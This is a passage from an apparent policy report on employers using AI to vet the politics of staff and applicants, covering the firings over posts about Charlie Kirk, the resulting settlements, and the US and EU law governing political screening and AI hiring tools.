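Other employers cited the public's reaction. Ball State University in Indiana received many angry calls and emails after Suzanne Swierc, a health educator, criticized Kirk. Some callers threatened to withhold donations, and at least one parent planned to withdraw her children, according to Fortune (2026). Such a reaction harms a university, but if it justifies dismissal, anyone who can organize enough angry calls can get an employee fired.

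Employers sometimes overstated the public reaction. Florida's wildlife agency told a court it had received "hundreds of citizen contacts" about the biologist Brittney Brown, who had reposted a joke about Kirk. The agency could produce only dozens of complaints, and the court sanctioned it, according to GBH (2026). The Iowa public defender's office fired Maria Ruhtenberg after one complaint and one question from a news site.

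### Lawsuits and settlements

No one has published a full breakdown by public and private employer. More than 350 of the 600 people worked in education, presumably most of them in public institutions. Private companies also fired people, including a human resources worker at an Arizona construction firm who had posted a video about Kirk's record.

All the resolved cases that GBH knew of in June 2026 involved public employees, who, unlike private-sector employees, have First Amendment protection against their employers. *Schools, Counties Losing Thousands After Firings Over Kirk Comments* (GBH and Jarrett, 2026) gives the amounts.

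| Employee | Public employer | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Tamar Shirinian, professor | University of Tennessee | $1,900,000 |
| Darren Michael, professor | Austin Peay State University, Tennessee | $500,000 |
| Brittney Brown, biologist | Florida wildlife agency | $485,000 |
| Michelle Mickens, teacher | Oglethorpe County schools, Georgia | $287,500 |
| Suzanne Swierc, health educator | Ball State University, Indiana | $225,000 |
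| Melisa Crook, teacher | Creston schools, Iowa | $145,000 |
| Maria Ruhtenberg, public defender | State of Iowa | $125,000 |

The seven settlements total about $3.7 million, of which Shirinian received more than half. Michael and Ruhtenberg got their jobs back, but Shirinian, Swierc and Crook did not, and neither did Brown, who said that getting her job back was all she had wanted.

A settlement doesn't establish that the employer broke the law, and courts have ruled both ways. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered the University of South Dakota to temporarily reinstate an art professor (Bloomberg Government, *South Dakota Professor's Reinstatement Ordered After Kirk Posts*, 2025). A judge also stopped Crook's district from firing her while her case continued (KWIT, 2026). But Shirinian lost her first motion six months before she received the largest payout (Bloomberg Law, *Professor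 Fails in Bid to Pause Leave Over Charlie Kirk Comment*, 2025).

In March 2026 a judge permanently dismissed a claim by Lauren Stokes, whom the University of Mississippi had fired (Mississippi Free Press). A month later another judge refused to stop Texas from investigating teachers' posts about Charlie Kirk (Bloomberg Law, *Texas Teachers Fail to Halt Charlie Kirk Social Media Probes*, 2026). In Florida, one administrative judge recommended ending a teacher's suspension with back pay (Goñi-Lessan, *Florida court says teacher who made Kirk comments should be reinstated*, 2026). Another recommended in October 2026 that the state drop a misconduct case against a teacher over a post celebrating Kirk's killing (Goñi-Lessan, *Court suggests Florida teacher shouldn’t be punished for celebrating Charlie Kirk’s death*, 2026).

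Other cases are pending, including one in Florida set for trial in June 2027, according to the ACLU of Florida. Most of the people who lost work will probably never get a ruling. By November 2025 Reuters had found at least 19 lawsuits, about one for every 32 people disciplined.

### What automation would change

No report has emerged of anyone using AI to collect the posts about Kirk or to decide whom to dismiss. Volunteers did the work, so the demand for this kind of vetting doesn't depend on AI. Employers have also dismissed people over other issues. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites counts of 22 academics dismissed in 2020, mostly for comments that others considered insensitive, and more than 160 people fired in 2024 in connection with pro-Palestinian advocacy.

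The volunteers ran short of time to read. Scott Presler, an influencer who posted about 70 or so people, told his followers "Can't keep up with all of you", and the message drew more than 2,700 replies within a day. A language model could have sorted those replies in minutes for very little money. Finding out who wrote 60,000 posts and where those people work would cost far more, perhaps $180,000 at Chen and colleagues' price per profile. A well-funded group could afford that.

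A longer list would contain more mistakes. Reuters found at least five people whom the campaign blamed for someone else's comments. If a tool named 60,000 people and one identification in ten was wrong, as in Lermen and colleagues' tests, it would wrongly accuse 6,000 people. The error rate should be lower for people who post under their own names, but impersonation would still cause errors. Fortune (2025) reported that Ali Nasrati, a Walmart worker, was harassed over a fake account that used his full name and photographs from his Instagram and LinkedIn pages.

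Automated searches of public posts would have missed some of the people in the table. Ruhtenberg and Swierc had limited their posts to friends, and someone who could see the posts passed them on. Automated searches would most increase the risk for people whose public posts would otherwise go unnoticed. An employer could search its staff's public posts after every controversial event, without waiting for a complaint.

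Language models could also write the complaints. Crook's school district received more than 250 calls and emails in five days. One person with a language model could produce that many differently worded emails in an afternoon, and an employer would have trouble telling them from real complaints by the public. Nobody has reported that this happened in the Kirk cases.

### Whether staff censor themselves

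People who think their employer is watching seem to say less, though the evidence from these cases is anecdotal. Berg and Gedeon spoke to more than two dozen federal employees. Some at the State Department ran a sink or a white noise machine to cover their conversations. Staff at the US Agency for International Development moved to Signal and WhatsApp after the agency's acting head appeared in a group chat with more than 40 contractors.

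After the Kirk dismissals, scores of people who had posted about him deleted their posts or locked their accounts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Ruhtenberg no longer discusses politics on Facebook, even though she won her case. A few people had the opposite reaction. Brown started speaking out again once her case was over, and the Arizona human resources worker said losing her job had "emboldened" her.

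Journalists tend to hear from people with strong feelings about being watched, so these accounts can't show how common self-censorship is. They also mix fear of employers with other fears, since someone who locks a social media profile after receiving death threats may be more afraid of strangers than of an employer. A better test would measure how employees' writing changes after their employer announces monitoring, and compare that with changes over the same period among similar employees at a workplace that announces nothing.

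At the EPA, the warning could have silenced employees even if the software did not exist. It would also have made any real search less useful, because employees who believed the warning would have kept their opinions out of Teams. The search would mostly have found people who had not heard the warning or did not believe it.

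## What United States law allows and forbids

In much of the United States, a private employer can legally reject an applicant for being a Democrat or a Republican. Federal discrimination law for private employers doesn't cover politics, and state laws vary. Government employers have much less freedom because the Constitution limits them.

### The gap in federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. It bars employers with at least 15 employees from rejecting, dismissing or disadvantaging someone because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Other federal laws cover age (from 40), disability and genetic information, but none covers politics. Under a Title VII clause still in force, nothing an employer does to a member of the Communist Party counts as an unlawful employment practice.

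The First Amendment doesn't protect applicants or employees from private companies, because it restrains only the government. Finkin (2025) observes in *Social Media, Social Sensibilities, and the Employment Relationship* that unless a law clearly directs otherwise, American society lets employers judge applicants' speech, even when those judgements are "idiosyncratic or anachronistic".

Federal labour law protects union activity. Employers may not refuse to hire people for belonging to a union, which would make much of what the Consulting Association did to British bricklayers illegal in the United States. The same law protects employees who act together over pay or conditions, including on social media. Kelley and McGehee explain to employers in *Politics in the Workplace and the Risks of Social Media* that political posts qualify only if they are closely enough connected to work. A post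 about a Senate race usually would not qualify.

### When politics stands in for race or religion

Title VII forbids employers from using political party as an excuse to reject Black applicants, because that is race discrimination. An employer with no such motive can still face a disparate impact claim, which challenges a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a legally protected group.

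Suppose 85% of a company's Black applicants and 45% of its white applicants are Democrats, which is not far from the split among American voters. If the company rejects every Democrat, it keeps 15% of the Black applicants and 55% of the white ones. The ratio of the two rates is

0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 0.27

Guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. A much less accurate filter would also produce a ratio below 0.8. If the filter had 80% recall and 80% specificity, the company would keep 29% of the Black applicants and 53% of the white ones, a ratio of 0.55.

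The company would then have to show that the filter was related to the job and necessary for the business, which would be very difficult for an accounting post. A filter against Republicans would reject white applicants at a higher rate, and they can also sue under Title VII. But many political views vary much less by race. A company that rejected critics of a tax cut might reject applicants of every race at the same rate, and then they would have no claim.

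A filter against posts opposing abortion would probably remove a larger share of evangelical Christians than of other applicants. Friedman (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC’s Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* that the disparate impact rules also cover religion, though people seldom use them that way. An applicant whose post attributed her views to her faith might not need statistics, because she could claim that the company rejected her for her religion. But a strongly held political belief isn't a religion. In the 1970s, federal courts rejected a Title VII claim by a man fired for belonging to the Ku Klux Klan.

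Posts about Israel and Gaza often involve religion, ethnicity and national origin as well as politics. Kelley and McGehee warn that employers who punish people for such posts risk discrimination suits. A law firm that asks applicants about protests over Gaza, as Sullivan & Cromwell planned to, therefore takes more legal risk than one that asks for their views on tax policy.

The federal government has largely stopped helping people bring disparate impact claims. In April 2025 an executive order made these claims a low priority for federal agencies. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that its guidelines, including those containing the 0.8 rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The office argued that the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race.

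The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and courts can disagree with it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it leaves private suits and state laws in place. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that fourteen state attorneys general declared on 17 September that they still considered disparate impact claims valid. But a rejected applicant knows only her own result, and without an agency to investigate, she would struggle to get the figures on other applicants that such a claim requires.

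### State and local protection

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, surveyed state and local laws in *Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity* (2012). He found that about half of Americans lived in places that protected at least some speech or political activity from retaliation by private employers. Some of the laws covered speech in general, and others covered only particular acts, such as signing a petition or donating to a campaign.

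The survey is now 14 years old. Its headline figure also overstates the protection applicants have, because some of the laws protect only current employees.

| Place | What the law protects | Does it cover applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | Party affiliation, actual or perceived | Yes |
| California | Political activities and affiliations | Yes |
| New York | Campaigning, fund-raising and running for office, outside work | Yes |
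| North Dakota | Lawful activity outside work | Yes |
| Colorado | Lawful activity outside work | No, only dismissal |
| South Carolina | Political opinions | No, only dismissal |
| Connecticut | Speech that the First Amendment would protect from the government | No, only discipline and dismissal |

The District of Columbia bans employment discrimination based on political affiliation, much as it does for race or religion. Its Human Rights Act defines affiliation as "belonging to or endorsing any political party", so it may not protect someone rejected for an opinion about abortion. But it covers "perceived" as well as actual affiliation, so an applicant would still have a claim if an employer rejected him because a language model wrongly labelled him a Republican. Seattle's law is broader and protects "political ideology", whether or not it is tied to a party.

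Section 1101 of California's Labor Code forbids any policy "controlling or directing, or tending to control or direct" employees' political activities or affiliations. Section 1102 forbids employers to influence employees' political activities by threatening dismissal. Both sections refer to employees, but section 98.6 extends the protection to applicants and entitles those who win their claims to the job and lost pay. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court ruled that political activity includes supporting a cause, in that case gay rights. An employer can still argue that one rejection doesn't amount to a "policy".

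New York's section 201-d forbids employers to refuse to hire someone because of lawful political activities in their own time. It defines those activities as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, and raising funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group. An applicant who knocked on doors for a Senate candidate is therefore protected, but one who only registered with a party or wrote angry posts about rent control might not be. Language models are particularly good at finding casual political opinions, which the definition leaves out.

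Connecticut's section 31-51q makes private employers liable for disciplining or dismissing employees for exercising their First Amendment rights, unless the speech substantially interferes with the employee's work or working relationships. Employees in Connecticut therefore have more freedom to criticize a president than those in New York, but the section does not protect job applicants.

A few laws restrict what information employers gather, rather than their employment decisions. Illinois and Michigan forbid employers to gather or keep records of an employee's political activities without written permission, with some exceptions. These laws would apply to an employer that searched its staff's posts after every controversial event, but they do not cover applicants.

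Kelley and McGehee count dozens of states that forbid employers from accessing employees' non-public accounts. Anyone can still read public posts. California goes further and generally forbids employers from asking applicants to "divulge any personal social media". An employer there might hesitate to ask whether an account belongs to the applicant, so the rule protects privacy but may make vetting less accurate.

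### Employers' freedom of association

The First Amendment also protects employers from the government, so a law that forces an organization to employ its political opponents may be unconstitutional. In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that New Jersey couldn't make the Scouts keep a gay scoutmaster, because his presence would interfere with the organization's message. The same reasoning applies easily to a gun-control charity that doesn't want a spokesman from the National Rifle Association.

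Courts have also applied First Amendment protection to employers' decisions about staff. The *News Tribune* of Tacoma moved Sandra Nelson, a reporter, to an editing job because of her political activism. Washington had a law protecting employees' political activity, but in 1997 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a newspaper's right to protect its editorial credibility overrode it. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed an anti-abortion pregnancy centre to pursue a similar challenge to a New York law that forbade employers to discriminate against employees for their reproductive decisions.

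The freedom-of-association argument is much weaker for a business with no political message. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), a law firm argued that freedom of association let it choose its partners without regard to Title VII's ban on sex discrimination, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. An accounting firm sends almost no message about socialism by employing a socialist. District of Columbia law makes a similar distinction by letting political organizations prefer people who share their views.

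Employers may have to answer for what their employees post, and some would say this is why they can't ignore employees' politics. In *Okonowsky v. Garland* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that a supervisor's sexist and racist Instagram posts could contribute to a hostile work environment, even though he wrote them outside work. The ruling gives employers a reason to act on posts that demean colleagues, whichever party the writer supports, but not to find out how an applicant votes.

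### Public employers

The Supreme Court developed the rule for government jobs in three patronage cases. *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) arose after a new Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, replaced Republican staff, including a bailiff. The Court ruled that the Constitution forbids such dismissals except in policymaking jobs.

In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), the Supreme Court replaced its earlier exception for policymaking and confidential employees with a better test. To fire someone for their party affiliation, the government must show that affiliation is "an appropriate requirement for the effective performance" of the job. The government could meet this test for a governor's speechwriter, but it couldn't for the assistant public defenders in the case. They exercised a good deal of judgement, but their duty was to their clients.

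*Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the rule to hiring, promotion and transfers, and is the closest of the three cases to modern vetting. Governor James Thompson had frozen hiring across about 60,000 state jobs and required his office to approve every exception. According to the plaintiffs, his staff checked whether applicants had voted in Republican primaries and had given money to the party. Employers can now look up much of this information in voter files and donation records. The Court ruled five to four that hiring people for ordinary jobs on this basis violated the First Amendment. The unions in *AFGE v. Kupor* rely on the same line of cases.

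A public employer can also break the rule by mistake. Jeffrey Heffernan, a police detective in Paterson, New Jersey, collected a campaign sign for his bedridden mother. His superiors thought he was supporting the mayor's opponent and demoted him. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that he could sue even though he had not taken part in the campaign. The same reasoning should help someone whom a state agency rejects because of a wrong inference about their politics.

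When a case concerns an employee's speech rather than party membership, courts use a balancing test that began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). They first ask whether the employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern. Speech that is part of the job is not protected. If the speech meets this first requirement, the court weighs its value against the disruption it causes.

*Rankin v. McPherson* (1987) shows how broad this protection can be. After the 1981 attempt to kill President Ronald Reagan, Ardith McPherson, a clerk in a Texas constable's office, told a colleague, "If they go for him again, I hope they get him." The constable fired her. The Court ruled for McPherson by five votes to four, partly because she had no public role and her remark had not disrupted the office's work. People who lost public jobs over posts about Charlie Kirk could cite her case, but their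 employers could reply that a post reaches far more people than a remark to a colleague.

Two statutes also protect federal applicants. Civil service law forbids officials to discriminate by political affiliation in career jobs. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it or a law enforcement investigation requires it. An agency that stored AI summaries of applicants' political posts would probably break this rule even if it never rejected anyone.

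Winning compensation is harder. People can sue state and local officials for damages over First Amendment violations, and all seven Kirk settlements described earlier came from state or local employers. But in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to allow such claims against individual federal officials.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 to control companies that compiled secret files on people. It applies to consumer reports, meaning reports on a person that an outside firm supplies for decisions such as hiring. The Act can make an employer reveal what it has read, but it doesn't forbid political vetting.

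The Fair Credit Reporting Act's definition of a consumer report, quoted in the complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, covers any information bearing on someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". A summary of an applicant's posts about abortion would qualify. The Act also covers reports used for promotion and retention, so it applies to repeat checks on employees, such as Fama's Pulse.

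When an employer uses a screening firm, the process should go as follows:

1. The employer tells the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and the applicant agrees in writing.
2. The employer certifies to the firm that it will follow the Act and won't use the report to break discrimination laws.
3. The firm compiles the report, using reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible. For most jobs paying under $75,000, it must leave out unfavourable information more than seven years old, apart from criminal convictions.
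4. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer sends a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights.
5. After the rejection, the employer sends a notice that names the firm. The applicant can dispute mistakes, and the firm usually has 30 days to investigate.

The accuracy rule doesn't guarantee a correct report. One firm searched a court website by an applicant's full name and date of birth, and twice reported a speeding conviction that belonged to the applicant's twin brother. In June 2026 a federal appeals court found the search reasonable, according to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit affirms consumer reporting agency’s reliance on court website* (2026). Many people share a name with someone who posts about politics, and a firm that attributed a stranger's opinions to one of them might likewise escape liability if it had carefully checked several identifiers.

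The right to dispute also covers only factual errors. An applicant can object that a post isn't hers or that the firm missed the sarcasm. If the report correctly shows that she opposes a border wall, she has nothing to dispute, and the employer can reject her for that view wherever state law allows.

Firms and employers that deliberately violate the Act owe each affected person $100 to $1,000 per violation, according to National Law Review. One violation for each of 1,000 applicants would cost $100,000 to $1 million. These sums make group lawsuits attractive to lawyers even when no applicant can prove that they lost the job because of a report. Courts have disagreed about whether applicants must show a concrete injury. A California appeals court revived a group suit over the trucking company CRST's disclosure forms after a trial judge had ended it for lack of a concrete injury, according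 to Proskauer's *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc., 120 Cal. App. 5th 1190 (2026)* (2026).

### The manager with a chatbot

None of these steps applies to a manager who looks up an applicant without outside help, because a manager reading posts for the company's own use isn't a consumer reporting agency. The Act regulates reports from such agencies, which are businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others.

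A chatbot complicates this because an outside company's software assembles and evaluates the information, often for a fee. An applicant's lawyer could argue that the chatbot's answer is effectively a report. The developer would reply that it sells a general tool, doesn't build it to supply reports on people, and restricts its use in hiring. The developer probably has the better argument, though no court seems to have decided the point.

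The Fair Credit Reporting Act might apply to a company that marketed an AI agent for checking applicants. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers that a third party's social media report may trigger the Act's full set of duties. A disclaimer wouldn't necessarily exempt the company, since the Federal Trade Commission warned app makers in 2013 that firms selling background checks must follow the Act whatever they call themselves.

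The law therefore gives applicants the least protection against the least careful kind of check, a manager's own search with a chatbot.

### The Eightfold case

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance on "background dossiers" and algorithmic scores for workers. The Bureau advised that a company could count as a consumer reporting agency if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scored workers for employers, or if it used public sources to produce the scores. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the withdrawal didn't change the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so courts can still reach the same conclusion.

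In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likely success. They allege that Eightfold gathers social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity without applicants' knowledge, and that applicants can neither see nor correct the result. To win, they must show that the scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold skipped the steps the law requires for such reports, but they don't have to prove that the scores are biased.

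Eightfold denies this. In a July brief, it described itself as a software company that doesn't compile files on applicants from third-party sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). On 4 August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on its motion to dismiss, and she does not appear to have ruled yet.

The complaint against Eightfold concerns general suitability, not politics. But Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests that the more a tool infers about someone's personal qualities, the stronger the case for treating its output as a consumer report. A political score inferred from years of posts would be a much clearer example of such inference than a comparison of job titles. If Eightfold wins because it used only what applicants and employers had supplied, the ruling would do little to protect firms that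 search public accounts.

### AI hiring laws

Several states and New York City have passed laws on AI in hiring, mostly in response to worries about discrimination by race, sex and disability. The table shows the status of these laws in early December 2026.

| Place | In force | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Since July 2023 | Yearly bias audits and notice to candidates |
| California | Since October 2025 | Applies discrimination law explicitly to automated systems |
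| California | From January 2027 | Further disclosure, and a right to opt out in some cases |
| Illinois | Since January 2026 | Forbids discriminatory AI decisions and requires notice |
| Colorado | From January 2027 | Notice and disclosure |

Colorado's original 2024 law would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit is still pending, and the detailed rules were still in draft when Epstein Becker Green described them. Illinois also lacks detailed rules, because in June the state withdrew its proposed rules for the notices.

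New York City barely enforced its law at first. In December 2025, state auditors called enforcement "ineffective", citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The city began issuing fines in 2026 of up to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

A politically biased tool could comply with most of these rules. New York's audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but not of different parties. Suppose 55% of a company's female applicants and 45% of its male applicants are Democrats. A tool that rejected every Democrat and kept everyone else would keep 45% of the women and 55% of the men, a ratio of 0.82, which would look acceptable under the EEOC's rule of thumb. The comparison by race would probably expose the tool if enough Black candidates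 applied, but the law only requires employers to publish the audit, not to drop a tool that does badly.

The discrimination rules in California and Illinois also cover only groups that each state's civil rights law already protects, and neither state's list includes politics. A Texas law in force since January 2026 is narrower, because it forbids only intentional discrimination against protected groups.

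Notice rules may do more against political vetting, because they apply regardless of who the victim is. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants which categories of personal data their hiring software analyses and how it assesses them. An applicant told that the software analyses her social media posts would at least know to ask about them. But applicants wouldn't learn from such a notice about a search that a manager does privately.

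### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether software companies share responsibility for biased hiring. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

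In another ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin allowed a claim that the software used "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Someone could make a similar argument about software that used party as a proxy for race. That argument would not help a person who objected only to the political filtering.

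She also ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from California. Fama is based in Los Angeles, so the same reasoning might apply to its reports on applicants in other states. But the ruling concerned the discrimination law, and California protects political activity under a different statute.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up this group and reject wider claims that could cover millions of applicants, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features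 and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

These are one side's claims, but they show how much a rejected applicant has to prove. The two sides still disagree about whom the software assessed, even after almost four years and with access to Workday's documents. Someone who suspected political vetting would face the same difficulty, and would usually have no federal discrimination law to sue under.

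### One applicant and three employers

Suppose Claire Nolan, an accountant, applies for similar jobs at a company in Texas, a company in California and a federal agency. She has volunteered for a Senate candidate and has criticized the president's immigration policy online. At each place, a manager asks a chatbot about her, reads its summary of her politics and turns her down. Each manager writes to a colleague, "Good CV, but too political for us."

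The Texas company probably broke no law. Texas makes it a crime to punish employees for how they voted, but Nolan isn't an employee, and the company rejected her for campaigning and posting. The state's AI law doesn't cover politics. Nolan probably has no right to see the search results, because the manager did the search. If the company had bought a report from a screening firm, she would have received a copy and could have corrected mistakes in it, but the company could still have rejected her.

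In California she has a good claim under the Labor Code, since both the volunteering and the posts count as political activity. The company might argue that this was one manager's decision, not a policy, but the words "for us" would help her answer that. If she won, she could get the job and her lost pay.

The federal agency has the weakest defence. An accountant's political party has nothing to do with the work, so the rejection breaks both the *Rutan* rule and civil service law, and keeping the chatbot's summary on file may break the Privacy Act. But the agency could argue that it would have chosen someone else anyway, which is an easy argument to make when 200 people have applied. Nolan would normally have to complain first to the Office of Special Counsel, which may decline to act.

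Her claims in California and against the agency depend heavily on the manager's message, which she will probably never see. All three employers are likely to send her similar polite rejection emails.

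## What European, British and international law allows and forbids

Claire Nolan would have much stronger legal protection if she applied for the same accounting job in Paris or Dublin. American law mostly deals with what an employer does once it knows an applicant's politics. European data protection law also restricts looking for that information, so a company could break the law by looking up her politics even if it then hired her.

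### Political opinions as sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. It covers almost anything a company does on a computer with information about a person, including searching for, reading and storing it. A manager who asks a chatbot about an applicant therefore has to comply with the GDPR. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act probably doesn't apply to the same search.

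The central rule, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits using data "revealing" a person's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership and a few other traits, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rule up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A language model may infer someone's politics from posts that never mention a party, so it matters whether an inference counts as "revealing" an opinion. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in 2022 that data that can indirectly reveal sensitive information gets the same protection as data that states it. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. Some declarations named a spouse or partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation.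 *Special category data by inference*, a law firm's commentary on Inside Privacy, interprets the ruling as extending to political views.

An employer that asks a model for an applicant's politics is covered by the prohibition on any plausible reading, because the answer is explicitly about political opinions. The courts haven't settled how far the prohibition extends beyond such cases. A clever enough reader can learn a little about someone's politics from almost anything, so even a shopping list could become sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so an applicant whom a model wrongly labelled a socialist could still complain.

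### Consent and public posts

An employer in Europe could ask applicants for explicit consent, as American screening firms do, but a signed form that satisfies American law may give the employer very little legal protection. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and someone who needs a job can't easily say no. In 2017 the EU's data protection regulators advised that employees' consent is "highly unlikely" to be valid unless they can refuse without adverse consequences, according to Wikborg Rein's *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2018).

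The Court narrowly interprets the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", which matters to employers because most vetting relies on public posts. The Meta case partly concerned people who click "Like" or "Share" buttons on other websites. FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) explains that a click makes data public only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand to show it to an unlimited number of people.

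The table applies that test to things an employer might find. Courts haven't ruled on most of these situations, so the answers are estimates.

| What the employer finds | Has the applicant made a political opinion public? |
|---|---|
| A post praising a party, on an open account in her own name | Probably |
| The same post, visible only to friends | No |
| A post under a pseudonym that software has linked to her | Doubtful, because she never made the link public |
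| A party guessed from her public posts about food and football | Probably not |
| A stranger's photograph of her at a rally | Doubtful, because someone else published it |

People who make one fact about themselves public don't lose legal protection for related data. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this didn't entitle Meta to collect other data about his orientation and use it for advertising. By the same reasoning, an applicant who names her party on her profile hasn't given an employer permission to compile a fuller record of her politics from ten years of posts.

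An employer can use an openly political post without breaching Article 9, but it still needs a general legal ground for using the data, and has to show that it needs the data for a legitimate purpose. The 2017 guidance, which also covered applicants' social media profiles, required the information to be "relevant to the performance of the job", according to The Irish Times' *EU regulators clamp down on employer social media searches*. A political party hiring a spokesman could meet that standard, but a company hiring an accountant would struggle. The guidance isn't binding, though the regulators who wrote it also enforce the law.

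Most of the other exceptions have little to do with hiring. Political parties, unions and churches may use data about their members and regular contacts, but this exception doesn't obviously cover a stranger who applies for a job. National laws can allow further uses for reasons of "substantial public interest", and Germany's loyalty checks on civil servants presumably depend on such an exception.

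The GDPR could also help Nolan with her biggest problem in the United States, that she would never see the manager's message. Anyone can ask an organization for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, and the organization normally has a month to reply. The manager's message, "Good CV, but too political for us", is personal data about Nolan. But she would have to think to ask for it, and if the manager had only made the remark aloud, there would be no record to disclose.

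### Limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Employers can rely on a few exceptions, but if the decision uses political opinions, they need the applicant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

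An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve whatever the software recommends. The Court made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. A screening firm's political scores could also count as automated decisions, even if a recruiter signed every rejection. The applicant would need evidence of how much the recruiter relied on the score, which is hard for an outsider to get.

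In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law that would have weakened Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi, says a draft by the member states dropped that part. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament still hadn't settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing rules therefore still apply.

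### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others it classes as high-risk. The high-risk uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, as well as decisions about promotion and dismissal. The Act exempts some tools that do only minor tasks, but never tools that profile people, so software that infers applicants' politics couldn't be exempt.

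The companies that make high-risk systems will have to:

- assess the risks and examine their data for bias
- document how the system works and how accurate it is
- design it to keep logs and to let people oversee it.

Employers will have to follow the maker's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. They must tell applicants that they are using such a system, and tell staff before using one on them. A rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the system played in the decision. An employer that turned a general chatbot into a screening tool might take on the maker's duties, because it would have changed the chatbot's purpose.

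None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 for employment and other stand-alone uses, as the National Law Review explains. The EU published the amendment on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards companies need. By October they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament still updates.

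Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to sort individuals by political opinion. An employer therefore can't use software that guesses applicants' politics from their LinkedIn photographs. The text of a post isn't biometric data, so the ban doesn't stop an employer from having a language model read what applicants write.

A separate ban on "social scoring" might cover political vetting. It forbids rating people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics over time if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. A political score drawn from years of posts and used to reject an accountant seems to fit. An employer would argue that checking someone's public conduct is related to hiring them, and no court appears to have decided the question.

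### Equality law in the EU and France

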